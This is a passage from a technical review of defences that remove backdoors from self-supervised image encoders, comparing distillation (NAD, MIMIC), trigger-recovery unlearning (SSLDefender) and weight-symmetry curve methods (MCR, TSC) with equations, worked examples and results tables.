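A clean encoder would have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 10% on STL-10, and Jia and colleagues measured 37.53% for one on SVHN. The students with fresh weights were close to or below these baselines, while the student that started from the suspect's weights was well above both. That student's average ASR was 27.50%, higher than the fine-tuned teacher's 21.60%, so distillation restored some of the backdoor.

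The argument against NAD is therefore right about its choice of student, but it doesn't rule out distillation in general. How much accuracy NAD loses is harder to determine. Two groups adapted it to encoders attacked by BadEncoder. Accuracy fell by about five points on average in Han, Sun and colleagues' tests, but by 23 points on a CIFAR-10 encoder in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The gap is so large that much of the loss must come from how each group adapted the method.

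### MIMIC

MIMIC, the defence by Han, Sun and colleagues, uses the suspect encoder as the teacher without fine-tuning it. The student has the same architecture but starts from random weights. MIMIC first sets how much the student should imitate each layer, then trains the student.

The layer weights come from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

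$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, a measure of uncertainty, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. For each layer $l$, a small neural network estimates the mutual information $m_l$ between the layer's output and the encoder's final features on clean images. The weight of the layer is

$$\beta_l = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\frac{m_l - \bar{m}}{\sigma(m)}$$

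where $\bar{m}$ and $\sigma(m)$ are the mean and standard deviation over all layers, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are constants. If four layers have estimates of 1, 1, 3 and 3, with $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.5$, their weights are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5.

Han, Sun and colleagues describe this step as locating benign knowledge, and they prove that $m_l$ never decreases from one layer to the next. The proof assumes only that each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output. This holds for clean and backdoored encoders, and for images with and without a trigger, so the proof cannot be used to separate benign knowledge from the backdoor.

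In one backdoored encoder, the measured mutual information rose with depth for clean images but stayed negligible for triggered ones. BadEncoder would produce this pattern anyway, because it gives all triggered images nearly the same features, and nearly constant features carry little information. The weights mostly make the student imitate deeper layers more closely, and a fixed schedule that rises with depth might work just as well.

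The student then minimises $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$. The first two terms form the clone loss:

$$L_0 = d\big(f(x),\, f'(x)\big), \qquad L_1 = \text{the contrastive loss of } f' \text{ on the clean images}$$

$L_0$ is plain imitation. $L_1$ makes the student learn from the images themselves as well as from the teacher. The third term is the attention loss:

$$L_2 = \sum_{l} \beta_l \left\| \frac{a(A^l)}{\|a(A^l)\|_2} - \frac{a(A'^l)}{\|a(A'^l)\|_2} \right\|_2, \qquad a(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |A_i|^p$$

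$A^l$ and $A'^l$ are the activations of layer $l$ in the teacher and the student. Each has $C$ channels, and each channel $A_i$ is a grid of values covering the image. The function $a$ sums the channels into one map, and the exponent $p$ emphasises strong activations.

The attention loss compares where two networks respond, but not which channels respond. Suppose an image has two regions and a layer has two channels. If the teacher's channels are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, its attention map with $p = 2$ is $(9, 1)$. A student with the two channels swapped has the same map, so the attention loss is zero.

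This freedom may explain why the attention loss helps. With the clone loss alone, the student had an ASR of 69.04%, even though it started from random weights. The full method reduced the ASR to 1.36% on the same pair of datasets. Han, Sun and colleagues explain that the clone loss copies the teacher's complete features, including part of the backdoor. The student never saw a trigger, so the backdoor must have reached it through clean images. The trigger was a plain white square, and many photographs contain white areas, so the teacher's response to white may have been enough to transfer the backdoor.

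The table below shows the results with 2,000 clean images. Each row lists the dataset used to train the ResNet-18 encoder and the one used for the downstream classifier. Cells give ACC, then ASR, in percent.

| Encoder / classifier | BadEncoder, before | After | SSL-Backdoor, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / GTSRB | 83.37 / 99.09 | 81.33 / 1.36 | 80.09 / 67.72 | 76.86 / 3.19 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 68.71 / 99.02 | 75.32 / 12.31 | 66.08 / 80.03 | 69.96 / 12.14 |
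| CIFAR-10 / STL-10 | 75.98 / 99.73 | 72.22 / 8.86 | 73.48 / 36.84 | 75.12 / 10.35 |
| STL-10 / GTSRB | 79.54 / 91.24 | 76.71 / 0.75 | 78.12 / 39.13 | 78.41 / 5.23 |
| STL-10 / SVHN | 63.29 / 99.93 | 70.75 / 18.05 | 58.73 / 60.33 | 64.80 / 16.22 |
| STL-10 / CIFAR-10 | 86.91 / 97.03 | 84.31 / 7.51 | 81.03 / 20.07 | 81.61 / 11.96 |

MIMIC removed almost all of both backdoors, measured against the clean-encoder baselines. For BadEncoder, average ACC rose from 76.30% to 76.77%, but only because it rose on SVHN. On the other four pairs, ACC fell by two to four points.

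A defender who doesn't know whether an encoder has a backdoor also needs to know what MIMIC does to a clean one. Han, Sun and colleagues report accuracies of 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32% after applying it to clean CIFAR-10 encoders. These match the figures for the BadEncoder encoders above to the second decimal place, which would be an unlikely coincidence for separate training runs. MIMIC's effect on the accuracy of clean encoders is therefore still uncertain.

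### SSLDefender

SSLDefender combines distillation with a search for the trigger. Like DECREE, it looks for a pattern that gives all images similar features, so it needs neither labels nor clusters. Several small networks $G_1, \dots, G_k$, called generators, turn random noise $\delta$ into candidate triggers. For a candidate $\Delta$ and a batch of $B$ images, the average similarity is

$$S(\Delta) = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{p=1}^{B}\sum_{q=1}^{B} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_p \oplus \Delta),\, f(x_q \oplus \Delta)\big)$$

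The generators minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[\max\big(0,\, \epsilon_i - S(G_i(\delta))\big) - \eta\, I\big(G_i(\delta);\, \delta'\big)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is a positive weight. The first term pushes the similarity up to a threshold $\epsilon_i$ between 0 and 1, which differs between generators. The second rewards mutual information between the trigger and the noise $\delta'$, which discourages a generator from producing the same pattern every time. Zhang and colleagues print the similarity with a minus sign, which would drive triggered images apart. The version here has the sign that their description requires.

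In the second stage, the suspect encoder is the student and a fine-tuned copy is the teacher. The student minimises

$$\alpha\, \tilde{W}(P^S_c, P^S_b) + \beta\, \tilde{W}(P^S_c, P^T_c)$$

$P^S_c$ and $P^S_b$ are the student's features for clean images and for images with the recovered trigger, and $P^T_c$ is the teacher's features for clean images. The first term trains the student to unlearn the trigger, and the second preserves its accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly pairs a recovered trigger with a teacher, but its teacher is a frozen copy of the poisoned model.

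The sliced Wasserstein distance $\tilde{W}$ compares two sets of feature vectors as a whole. It projects both sets onto many directions, sorts the values along each direction, and compares values of the same rank. Suppose three clean images have values of 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, and the trigger moves all of them to 3. The squared differences are 4, 1 and 0, so the distance along this direction is $\sqrt{5/3} \approx 1.29$.

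If the trigger instead swapped the features of the first and third images, the sorted values would be unchanged and the distance would be zero. The loss can therefore miss a trigger that rearranges features among images without changing their overall distribution. It easily detects a trigger like BadEncoder's, which collapses the features onto one point.

Zhang and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the clean data, drawn from the test set. The table shows ACC, then ASR, for CIFAR-10 encoders. PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder are data-poisoning attacks that combine images of the target with other content.

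| Attack | SimCLR, before | After | MoCo, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 77.04 / 27.93 | 76.44 / 4.36 | 75.11 / 22.06 | 72.99 / 5.00 |
| PoisonedEncoder | 75.64 / 32.93 | 73.68 / 1.19 | 75.40 / 23.31 | 67.45 / 0.34 |
| CorruptEncoder | 78.40 / 36.58 | 72.10 / 0.54 | 74.76 / 33.48 | 64.36 / 0.66 |
| BadEncoder | 80.98 / 98.92 | 81.16 / 0.58 | 80.37 / 99.61 | 80.00 / 0.97 |

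Removing BadEncoder's backdoor, by far the strongest, reduced accuracy very little, while removing CorruptEncoder's much weaker backdoor reduced it by 6 to 10 points. On a backdoored CLIP image encoder, SSLDefender lowered the attack success rate from over 99% to about 2% or less, but accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points, depending on the downstream dataset.

The reported error margins can't all be right. For PoisonedEncoder with MoCo, Zhang and colleagues give a mean attack success rate of 0.34% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.88. A success rate can't be negative, so five runs with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most 0.76. The large reductions are probably real, but small differences between rows mean little.

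Both parts of the method seem necessary. Against BadEncoder on the SimCLR encoder, the teacher term alone left an ASR of 65.27%, which is expected because the student starts with the suspect's weights. The unlearning term alone reduced the ASR to 0.94%, but ACC fell from 80.98% to 73.54%. Recovering the trigger also matters. On a BYOL encoder, unlearning three random patterns left ASRs of 41% to 77%, compared with 1.89% for the recovered trigger.

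That last experiment covered only BadEncoder. It is less clear why the search works on poisoning attacks, which don't have to make triggered images similar. SSLDefender still reduced the attack success rate of a frequency-based trigger from 89.79% to 0.62%. Zhang and colleagues say the recovered pattern doesn't need to match the attacker's, only to capture what the backdoor does.

### Clean images and training time

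MIMIC requires training a whole encoder from random weights, and a small network for each layer to estimate mutual information. Han, Sun and colleagues tested it with 1% to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. With fewer images, ACC was lower and the ASR was higher. MIMIC still lowered the ASR when 25% of the defender's images were poisoned, which is reassuring if the images came from the web. The defender also has to set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ high enough, above about 0.4 and 1,000 in their tests, without being able to measure the ASR.

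SSLDefender starts from trained weights and seems to need fewer images. With 1% of the clean data, the ASR after unlearning was 0.8% for BadEncoder and less than 10% for the other attacks. On a consumer graphics card, recovering the trigger took 63 seconds and 100 rounds of unlearning took 112 seconds. Retraining the encoder for 100 rounds took 1,601 seconds and would require the full training set. The main experiments used 500 rounds of unlearning, which would take about ten minutes including trigger recovery.

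SSLDefender became less effective when Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the defender's CIFAR-10 images with images from other datasets. The table lists accuracy (ACC), then attack success rate (ASR), after the defence.

| Replacement images | SSL-Backdoor | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.42 / 2.09 | 84.08 / 1.89 |
| STL-10 | 79.58 / 15.24 | 80.59 / 8.21 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 72.39 / 18.48 | 73.47 / 6.60 |
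| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.13 / 11.82 | 75.17 / 6.22 |

The reported accuracy cost of 3% matches only the result for BadEncoder with STL-10 images. With traffic signs, SSL-Backdoor kept more than half of its original attack success rate of 30.93%, and accuracy was 15 points lower than with CIFAR-10 images alone.

Variety may partly make up for the mismatch. When Pang and colleagues cleaned CIFAR-10 classifiers with 2,500 images from Tiny-ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes, the Blended attack's ASR was still 61.75%. With 20,000 images from 1,000 classes, the ASR fell to 11.87%. It also tended to fall when they used more classes but kept the number of images at 2,000. Our team's assorted photographs may therefore suit distillation better than the same number of pictures of one kind of object, although these tests were on classifiers.

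## Removing a backdoor through weight symmetry

In distillation, a student that starts from the suspect encoder's weights tends to keep the backdoor, while one that starts from random weights has to relearn everything. Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), a defence by Peng and colleagues, is a compromise between the two. The defender mixes the suspect encoder's weights with a rearranged copy of them, then trains the mixture on clean images.

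TSC doesn't use a trigger, whether recovered, planted or simulated. A backdoor works when the network's loss on triggered images is low, counting the attacker's target as the right answer, so removing the backdoor means raising that loss. A defender with triggered images could raise it directly. Peng and colleagues argue that a defender without them can move the weights into a region where the backdoor is unlikely to work.

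### Reordering the neurons

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. If a defender swaps two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. This is permutation symmetry. For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$, the reordered weights are

$$W_1' = P_1 W_1, \qquad W_l' = P_l W_l P_{l-1}^\top \;\; (1 < l < L), \qquad W_L' = W_L P_{L-1}^\top$$

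Each $P_l$ is a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. It reorders the outputs of layer $l$, and $P_l^\top$ in the next layer undoes the reordering.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show what this does to a backdoor. The first input measures how much an image looks like a ship, and the second measures the trigger. The hidden neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The two outputs are scores for "ship" and for the attacker's target, "truck". The weights are

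$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A clean ship is the input $(1, 0)$. Its scores are $(1, 0)$, so the network answers "ship". A ship with the trigger is $(1, 1)$, and its scores are $(1, 2)$, so the network answers "truck". Swapping the hidden neurons gives

$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

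and both images get the same scores as before. The average of the two sets of weights is a different network:

$$\bar{W}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar{W}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

After averaging, the clean ship has hidden values of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and scores of $(0.5, 1)$, so the network wrongly answers "truck". The triggered ship still has scores of $(1, 2)$, so the backdoor still works.

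The damage to accuracy is typical of real networks. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that the straight line between two permuted copies of a trained network tends to cross a region of high loss. Researchers say the copies lie in different loss basins, regions of weight space where the loss stays low.

Neuron alignment is the attempt to bring two networks into the same basin by reordering one of them. For networks $A$ and $B$ and a set of images, it looks for the order

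$$\hat{P}_l = \arg\min_{P_l} \sum_{i} \big\| x_{i,l}^A - P_l\, x_{i,l}^B \big\|^2$$

where $x_{i,l}^A$ lists the activations of layer $l$ in network $A$ on image $i$. In the example, the clean ship produces activations of $(1, 0)$ in the original and $(0, 1)$ in the swapped copy. The squared distance is 2 if the copy keeps its order and 0 if the defender swaps its neurons back, so alignment undoes the swap.

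A layer with 512 neurons has too many possible orders to try them all. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two lists one-to-one, finds the best order from a table showing how well each neuron in $A$ matches each neuron in $B$. Peng and colleagues fill in this table with correlations between normalised activations. The defender only has to run both networks on the same images, so this step doesn't need labels.

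*Git Re-Basin* (2022) aligns independently trained ResNets by reordering their neurons, so that loss doesn't rise along a straight line between their weights. Finding the right order takes seconds to minutes. The method could not do the same for thin networks, which have few neurons per layer, so reordering doesn't account for all the differences between trained networks.

### Curves between two networks

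When the straight line between two networks crosses a region of high loss, a curve may still go around it. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses "mode connectivity" for low-loss paths of any shape between two trained networks, and "linear mode connectivity" for the special case of a straight line. The usual choice of curve is a quadratic Bézier curve:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_m + t^2\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

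The ends $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of the two networks. The control point $\theta_m$ is a third full set of weights that determines how the curve bends. At $t = 0.25$, $\theta_A$ is multiplied by $0.75^2 = 0.5625$, $\theta_m$ by $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$, and $\theta_B$ by $0.25^2 = 0.0625$.

Training changes only the control point:

1. Set $\theta_m$ halfway between the ends, which makes the curve a straight line.
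2. Draw a random $t$ between 0 and 1, and compute the loss of the network $\gamma(t)$ on the training images.
3. Change $\theta_m$ a little to lower that loss, and return to step 2.

Step 2 can use any training loss. Every point on the final curve is a complete network that the defender could use.

In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro and Chen (2020) found that aligning the neurons first makes it easier to learn a low-loss curve whose networks also do well on new images. TSC instead begins by misaligning the neurons.

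### Mode connectivity repair

*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes mode connectivity repair (MCR), which uses such curves to remove backdoors from classifiers. In the main experiments, the defender has two backdoored classifiers, trains a curve between them on clean labelled images, and picks a point near one end. The table compares this with fine-tuning one of the classifiers on the same images. Each cell gives ACC, then ASR, in percent.

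| Classifier | Clean images | MCR | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | 88 / 1.1 | 84 / 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 50 | 63 / 2.5 | 46 / 2.8 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 2,500 | 96 / 2.5 | 96 / 14 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | 89 / 4.3 | 89 / 63 |

On CIFAR-10, MCR and fine-tuning both removed the backdoor, but MCR gave higher accuracy. On SVHN, MCR removed far more of the backdoor than fine-tuning did. Adding random noise to the weights did not remove it. When Zhao and colleagues tried this on the CIFAR-10 classifiers, using a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two sets of weights, ACC fell below 25% while the ASR stayed above 90%. The backdoor was more robust than the network's ordinary abilities, as in the two-neuron example.

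The team has only one encoder, so it would need the single-model version of MCR, which connects the suspect network to a fine-tuned copy of itself by a curve. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this version on a classifier where fine-tuning had already disabled the trigger. With 250 images, the point at $t = 0.25$ on the curve was also free of the backdoor, but it was less accurate than the fine-tuned classifier, which would have been the better choice for a defender.

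Backdoors that survive fine-tuning are harder to remove. When Peng and colleagues applied MCR to a CIFAR-10 classifier with the SSBA backdoor, the ASR fell only from 94.91% to 92.06%. They found that the suspect model and its fine-tuned copy lay in the same basin and that the loss on triggered images stayed low along the whole curve between them.

The two-neuron network shows how this can happen. A clean ship activates only the first neuron. The second neuron outputs zero, so its weights receive no gradient (taking the slope of ReLU at zero as zero), and fine-tuning on clean ships leaves them unchanged. Both ends of the curve then contain the same backdoor weights. The control point starts with those weights too, and clean images produce no gradient to change them.

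Real networks do not separate the two tasks so completely, and MCR sometimes succeeds. Against a BadNet patch in CIFAR-10 classifiers, it left an ASR of 2.01% with 10% of the training data poisoned, 7.62% with 5%, and 18.06% with 1%. Against the Blended attack, the ASR stayed above 93% at all three poisoning rates.

In their experiments with two classifiers, Zhao and colleagues trained each one separately, so the classifiers' neurons were probably in different orders and the curve had to cross from one basin to another. That may be why MCR did better there than with a fine-tuned copy.

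### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

TSC creates a similar situation from a single network. One round has the following steps, starting from the suspect encoder's weights $\theta_s$:

1. Copy the encoder and un-align the copy. For each layer, the Hungarian algorithm now looks for the order that makes the copy's activations as different as possible from the original's:

$$P_l' = \arg\max_{P_l} \sum_i \big\| x_{i,l} - P_l\, x_{i,l} \big\|^2$$

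2. Train a Bézier curve between $\theta_s$ and the un-aligned copy, using clean images and the loss that originally trained the encoder.
3. Take the network at a fixed point $t$ on this curve.
4. Re-align that network with $\theta_s$ by reordering its neurons.
5. Train a second curve, between $\theta_s$ and the re-aligned network, and take the network at the same $t$.
6. Fine-tune the result briefly and use it as $\theta_s$ in the next round.

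The un-aligned copy in step 1 computes the same function as the suspect, so its backdoor works just as well. The first curve is meant to weaken the backdoor, but it also lowers accuracy. The second curve recovers some of that accuracy by returning part of the way to the suspect's weights.

The adversarial methods used labels to define the search loss, to give the weight update a target, and to decide when to stop. TSC does no search, so it needs no search loss. For a SimCLR encoder, the contrastive loss provides the target, and because this loss is computed from the images, it can also correct errors in the suspect encoder's features. TSC uses a fixed $t$ and a fixed number of rounds instead of a stopping rule.

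SimCLR's loss requires the projection head, which developers usually discard, so a defender who has only the encoder would have to train a new head or apply the loss directly to the features.

The method requires a moderate amount of computation. For CIFAR-10 encoders, Peng and colleagues trained each curve for 200 passes over 2,500 images. Two rounds involve four curves, so training processes two million images, counting repeats, which equals 40 passes over the full training set. They trained their own CTRL encoder on CIFAR-10 for 800 passes, so cleaning a similar encoder would take about 5% of the computation used to train it.

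### How clean images can reach the backdoor

Averaging alone leaves the backdoor in place, so any removal must come from the training on clean images. That training did not affect the backdoor in the original two-neuron network, so averaging must change how the training affects it.

In the averaged network, a clean ship has hidden values of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and a triggered ship has $(1, 1)$, exactly twice as much. The triggered ship's scores are therefore always double the clean ship's scores, whatever the second layer's weights are, and both images get the same answer. Suppose training corrects the clean ship by changing the second layer to

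$$\bar{W}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The clean ship's scores become $(1, 0.5)$ and the triggered ship's become $(2, 1)$. The network now classifies both as ships, so the backdoor has been removed without training on any triggered images. The averaging forced the trigger to share neurons with the ship feature, so training on clean ships could change the weights the trigger depended on.

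The removal is less certain closer to the suspect. At $t = 0.25$ on the straight line between the two copies, the clean ship has hidden values of $(0.75, 0.25)$. To correct it, gradient descent on the second layer adds some multiple $s$ of these values to the "ship" row and subtracts the same amount from the "truck" row. The scores are then

$$\text{clean: } (0.625 + 0.625s,\; 0.75 - 0.625s), \qquad \text{triggered: } (1 + s,\; 2 - s)$$

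The network classifies the clean ship image as a ship once $s$ exceeds 0.1, but it keeps classifying the triggered ship image as a truck until $s$ exceeds 0.5. If training stops between these values, the network is accurate but still has a working backdoor.

The correction here depends on knowing that the clean image is a ship. With an encoder and no labels, the contrastive loss has to supply the correction by penalising a mixture that no longer distinguishes one image from another.

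The un-alignment step may encourage this mechanism, though Peng and colleagues don't describe it and instead explain TSC in terms of basins. Activations differ most when the new order pairs neurons that are active on clean images with neurons that are silent. Un-alignment would therefore tend to mix active neurons with any backdoor neurons that stay almost silent on clean images. This tendency is weaker in practice because the algorithm normalises the activations first, so a nearly silent neuron stands out less.

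### What the theorem proves

The theoretical case for TSC rests on a result that Peng and colleagues number Theorem 4.2. It uses another way of writing the Bézier curve:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B + 2t(1-t)\,\tilde{\theta}_{A,B}$$

The first two terms are the straight line between the networks, and $\tilde{\theta}_{A,B}$ measures how far the curve bends away from it. The theorem also needs a measure of how differently two networks respond to a dataset $D$ at layer $l$:

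$$M_l(\theta_A, \theta_B; D) = \sum_i \big\| x_{i,l}^A - x_{i,l}^B \big\|^2$$

The theorem compares a curve from network $A$ to network $B$ with a curve from $A$ to a third network, $C$. All three are well-trained feedforward networks. It assumes that:

- the activation function and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in their input can change their output only by a proportionate amount;
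- $B$ responds at least as similarly to $A$ as $C$ does at every layer, so $M_l(\theta_A, \theta_B; D) \le M_l(\theta_A, \theta_C; D)$;
- the weights of $B$ and $C$ have the same norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) in each layer;
- the bends $\tilde{\theta}_{A,B}$ and $\tilde{\theta}_{A,C}$ also have the same norm in each layer.

Under these conditions, the average losses on the two curves have upper bounds $U_{A,B}$ and $U_{A,C}$, with $U_{A,B} \le U_{A,C}$. A corollary for reordered copies of one network is that the bound is lowest when the copy is aligned with $A$ and highest when it is un-aligned.

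Reordering neurons doesn't change the norm of a layer, so the third assumption always holds for permuted copies. The fourth is harder to justify, because training determines how far each curve bends, and TSC doesn't force two curves to bend equally. Tatro and Chen had published a similar theorem, which they said covered Bézier curves, but Peng and colleagues object that its proof covers only straight lines.

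A higher upper bound doesn't imply a higher loss. Two curves with bounds of 5 and 8 could have actual losses of 3 and 1. This can happen in the two-neuron network if the ship has a slightly weaker trigger, so that the input is $(1, 0.8)$. The suspect's scores are then $(1, 1.6)$, a lead of 0.6 for "truck", and the cross-entropy loss for the attacker's target is about 0.44. On a line from the suspect to an identical copy, the loss stays at 0.44. The line to the swapped copy has a higher bound under the theorem and should weaken the backdoor. Instead, the backdoor gets stronger, as the lead for "truck" grows to 0.9 at the midpoint and the loss falls to about 0.34.

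The theorem also does not distinguish between clean and triggered images. Un-alignment raises the bound for both, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge when they explain why TSC needs a second stage. In the abstract, they write that they "prove" that TSC amplifies the loss on poisoned samples while keeping clean accuracy bounded, which goes further than the theorem. In the introduction, they more accurately refer to the upper bound of the loss.

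The experiments support the stronger claim better than the proof does. Peng and colleagues plotted the loss along each curve for the SSBA classifier where MCR failed. On TSC's first curve, loss on triggered images rose steeply towards the middle, and loss on clean images also rose. On the second curve, loss on triggered images climbed gradually with distance from the suspect network, and some points had a much lower clean loss than the network from the first stage. Part of the backdoor remained after one round, but it was gone after three. These measurements come from a classifier trained with labels, whereas the evidence for encoders is the accuracy and attack success rate after the defence.

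### Results for SimCLR encoders

Peng and colleagues tested TSC and the single-model version of MCR, both trained with the contrastive loss, on encoders with BadEncoder backdoors. Each backdoor targeted a class in the downstream dataset. The defender had 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images for the CIFAR-10 encoders and 5% of ImageNet-100 for the ImageNet encoders.

| Encoder / classifier | ASR, no defence | ASR, MCR | ASR, TSC | ACC, no defence | ACC, MCR | ACC, TSC |
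|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / STL-10 | 99.65 | 7.92 | 4.44 | 76.74 | 74.93 | 71.11 |
| CIFAR-10 / GTSRB | 98.79 | 0.54 | 1.68 | 81.12 | 75.51 | 77.57 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 98.71 | 65.58 | 10.26 | 63.12 | 57.35 | 64.13 |
| ImageNet / STL-10 | 98.99 | 2.08 | 3.11 | 94.93 | 90.20 | 86.99 |
| ImageNet / GTSRB | 99.76 | 0.13 | 6.47 | 75.94 | 72.38 | 69.47 |
| ImageNet / SVHN | 99.21 | 34.15 | 3.64 | 72.64 | 71.27 | 66.44 |

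TSC reduced the ASR to about 10% or less in every case, while MCR failed on the CIFAR-10 encoder with SVHN. MCR's 34.15% on the other encoder with SVHN is harder to judge. It is close to the clean-encoder baseline of 37.53%, but that baseline includes images of the target class, which Peng and colleagues seem to have left out.

For the other four encoders, un-alignment brought little benefit. MCR already left an ASR below 8%, and with the ImageNet encoder it had a higher ACC and a lower ASR than TSC on STL-10 and GTSRB. So a curve inside one basin can sometimes remove a BadEncoder backdoor. But a defender cannot tell in advance whether MCR will be enough, and the argument for TSC is that it worked on all six encoders.

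TSC reduced accuracy by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 for MCR. Its losses were largest for the ImageNet encoder, at 6 to 8 points, possibly in part because the defender's images covered only 100 of the 1,000 classes that this encoder had learned. MCR lost at most 5 points on the same encoder with the same images, so TSC's path through another basin probably also reduces accuracy.

### How far along the curve, and how many rounds

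A defender without labels or triggers can't tune $t$ or the number of rounds, so the choice of default values matters. Peng and colleagues recommend $t = 0.25$ and two rounds for encoders, and $t = 0.4$ and three rounds for classifiers. With the classifier settings, TSC brought the ASR below 15% in all their tests.

Increasing $t$ towards 0.5 removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy. The suspect's weights have a coefficient of 0.5625 in the chosen network at $t = 0.25$, and only 0.36 at $t = 0.4$. Beyond 0.5 the effect reverses, as Peng and colleagues found with classifiers. At $t = 0.95$, accuracy is higher again and more of the backdoor remains. This makes sense because the far end of the first curve is the backdoored network with its neurons in a different order, so a point close to that end is almost the suspect again.

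The settings for encoders come from experiments with BadEncoder on a CIFAR-10 encoder and an STL-10 classifier, repeated three times for each combination. A single round at $t = 0.2$ removed the backdoor. Peng and colleagues chose higher values as a safety margin for other attacks, and advise cautious defenders to use even higher ones.

The team would therefore rely on settings that someone else chose with labels and a known trigger. The STL-10 result for the CIFAR-10 encoder doesn't independently test those settings, since it uses the same attack and pair of datasets used to choose them. The other five results in the table are better evidence, although they all involve BadEncoder too.

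The safety margin also damages the encoder. Each round moves the weights through a region where the loss on clean images is higher, and a few thousand images aren't enough to fully repair the damage. If the encoder never had a backdoor, this damage has no benefit.

### CLIP and its captions

Peng and colleagues also planted a BadEncoder backdoor in the image encoder of a released CLIP model and tried to remove it. The table shows results for linear probes and for zero-shot classification, in which CLIP chooses among class names without further training. Each cell gives ACC, then ASR, in percent.

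| Test | No defence | MCR | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, linear probe | 97.07 / 99.33 | 96.43 / 99.86 | 94.15 / 0.67 |
| Food101, linear probe | 72.58 / 97.91 | 72.36 / 96.62 | 69.33 / 1.04 |
| VOC 2007, linear probe | 76.07 / 99.83 | 75.47 / 99.92 | 78.42 / 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, linear probe | 86.36 / 99.98 | 84.36 / 99.45 | 79.31 / 1.32 |
| STL-10, zero-shot | 94.06 / 99.86 | 91.51 / 99.85 | 90.25 / 0.88 |
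| GTSRB, zero-shot | 29.94 / 99.44 | 24.66 / 99.34 | 17.24 / 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, zero-shot | 69.95 / 99.39 | 62.51 / 99.10 | 41.59 / 1.28 |

These results are the clearest evidence for un-alignment, because MCR left the backdoor fully working in every test and TSC removed nearly all of it. However, longer training might have helped MCR, as it did with the SimCLR encoders. Each curve here was trained for only two passes over about 120,000 images, in batches of 32,768. That is about seven weight updates if each image counts once per pass, or about 37 if each of its five captions counts separately. After so few updates, a curve that starts as a straight line between two similar networks will still be close to that line.

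TSC's effect on accuracy depended heavily on the downstream task. Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 28 points, while accuracy on VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs, rose slightly. Peng and colleagues report the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB results only in an appendix. They suggest that the defence images resembled VOC 2007 but not the other two datasets, so the encoder lost what it had learned about traffic signs and tiny images. For the team, this means the defence photographs should resemble the images the encoder will handle later.

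The defence images came from MS-COCO, a public collection of photographs with five captions each, about 600,000 captions in all. TSC uses the encoder's original training loss, which for CLIP compares images with captions. The CLIP experiment therefore needs no class labels, but like BI-BAU's version for CLIP, it relies on captions and on a text encoder that the defender has to trust. BadEncoder did not modify the text encoder, but another attacker might.

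The amount of data is also far greater than the team's several thousand photographs. It is small only compared with CLIP's 400 million training pairs, of which 120,000 would be 0.03%.

A team with a CLIP encoder and no captions could try TSC with the SimCLR loss instead, though Peng and colleagues did not test this version. They used that loss on the same image encoder when they planted the backdoor, so it would at least run. But the SimCLR loss doesn't keep the image features matched to the text encoder, so zero-shot classification could fail even if a linear probe still worked.

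## Which method removes more, and at what cost

SSL-Cleanse reconstructs a trigger and trains the encoder to ignore it. TSC moves the encoder's weights and retrains it on clean images, without reconstructing a trigger. If TSC removes as much of the backdoor, a defender doesn't need to find the trigger. The before-and-after figures from each method's developers aren't comparable, because each team used different encoders, attacks and settings. Peng and colleagues ran both defences on the same backdoored encoders, so their results are the best starting point for a comparison, although TSC is their own method.

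### With and without a trigger search

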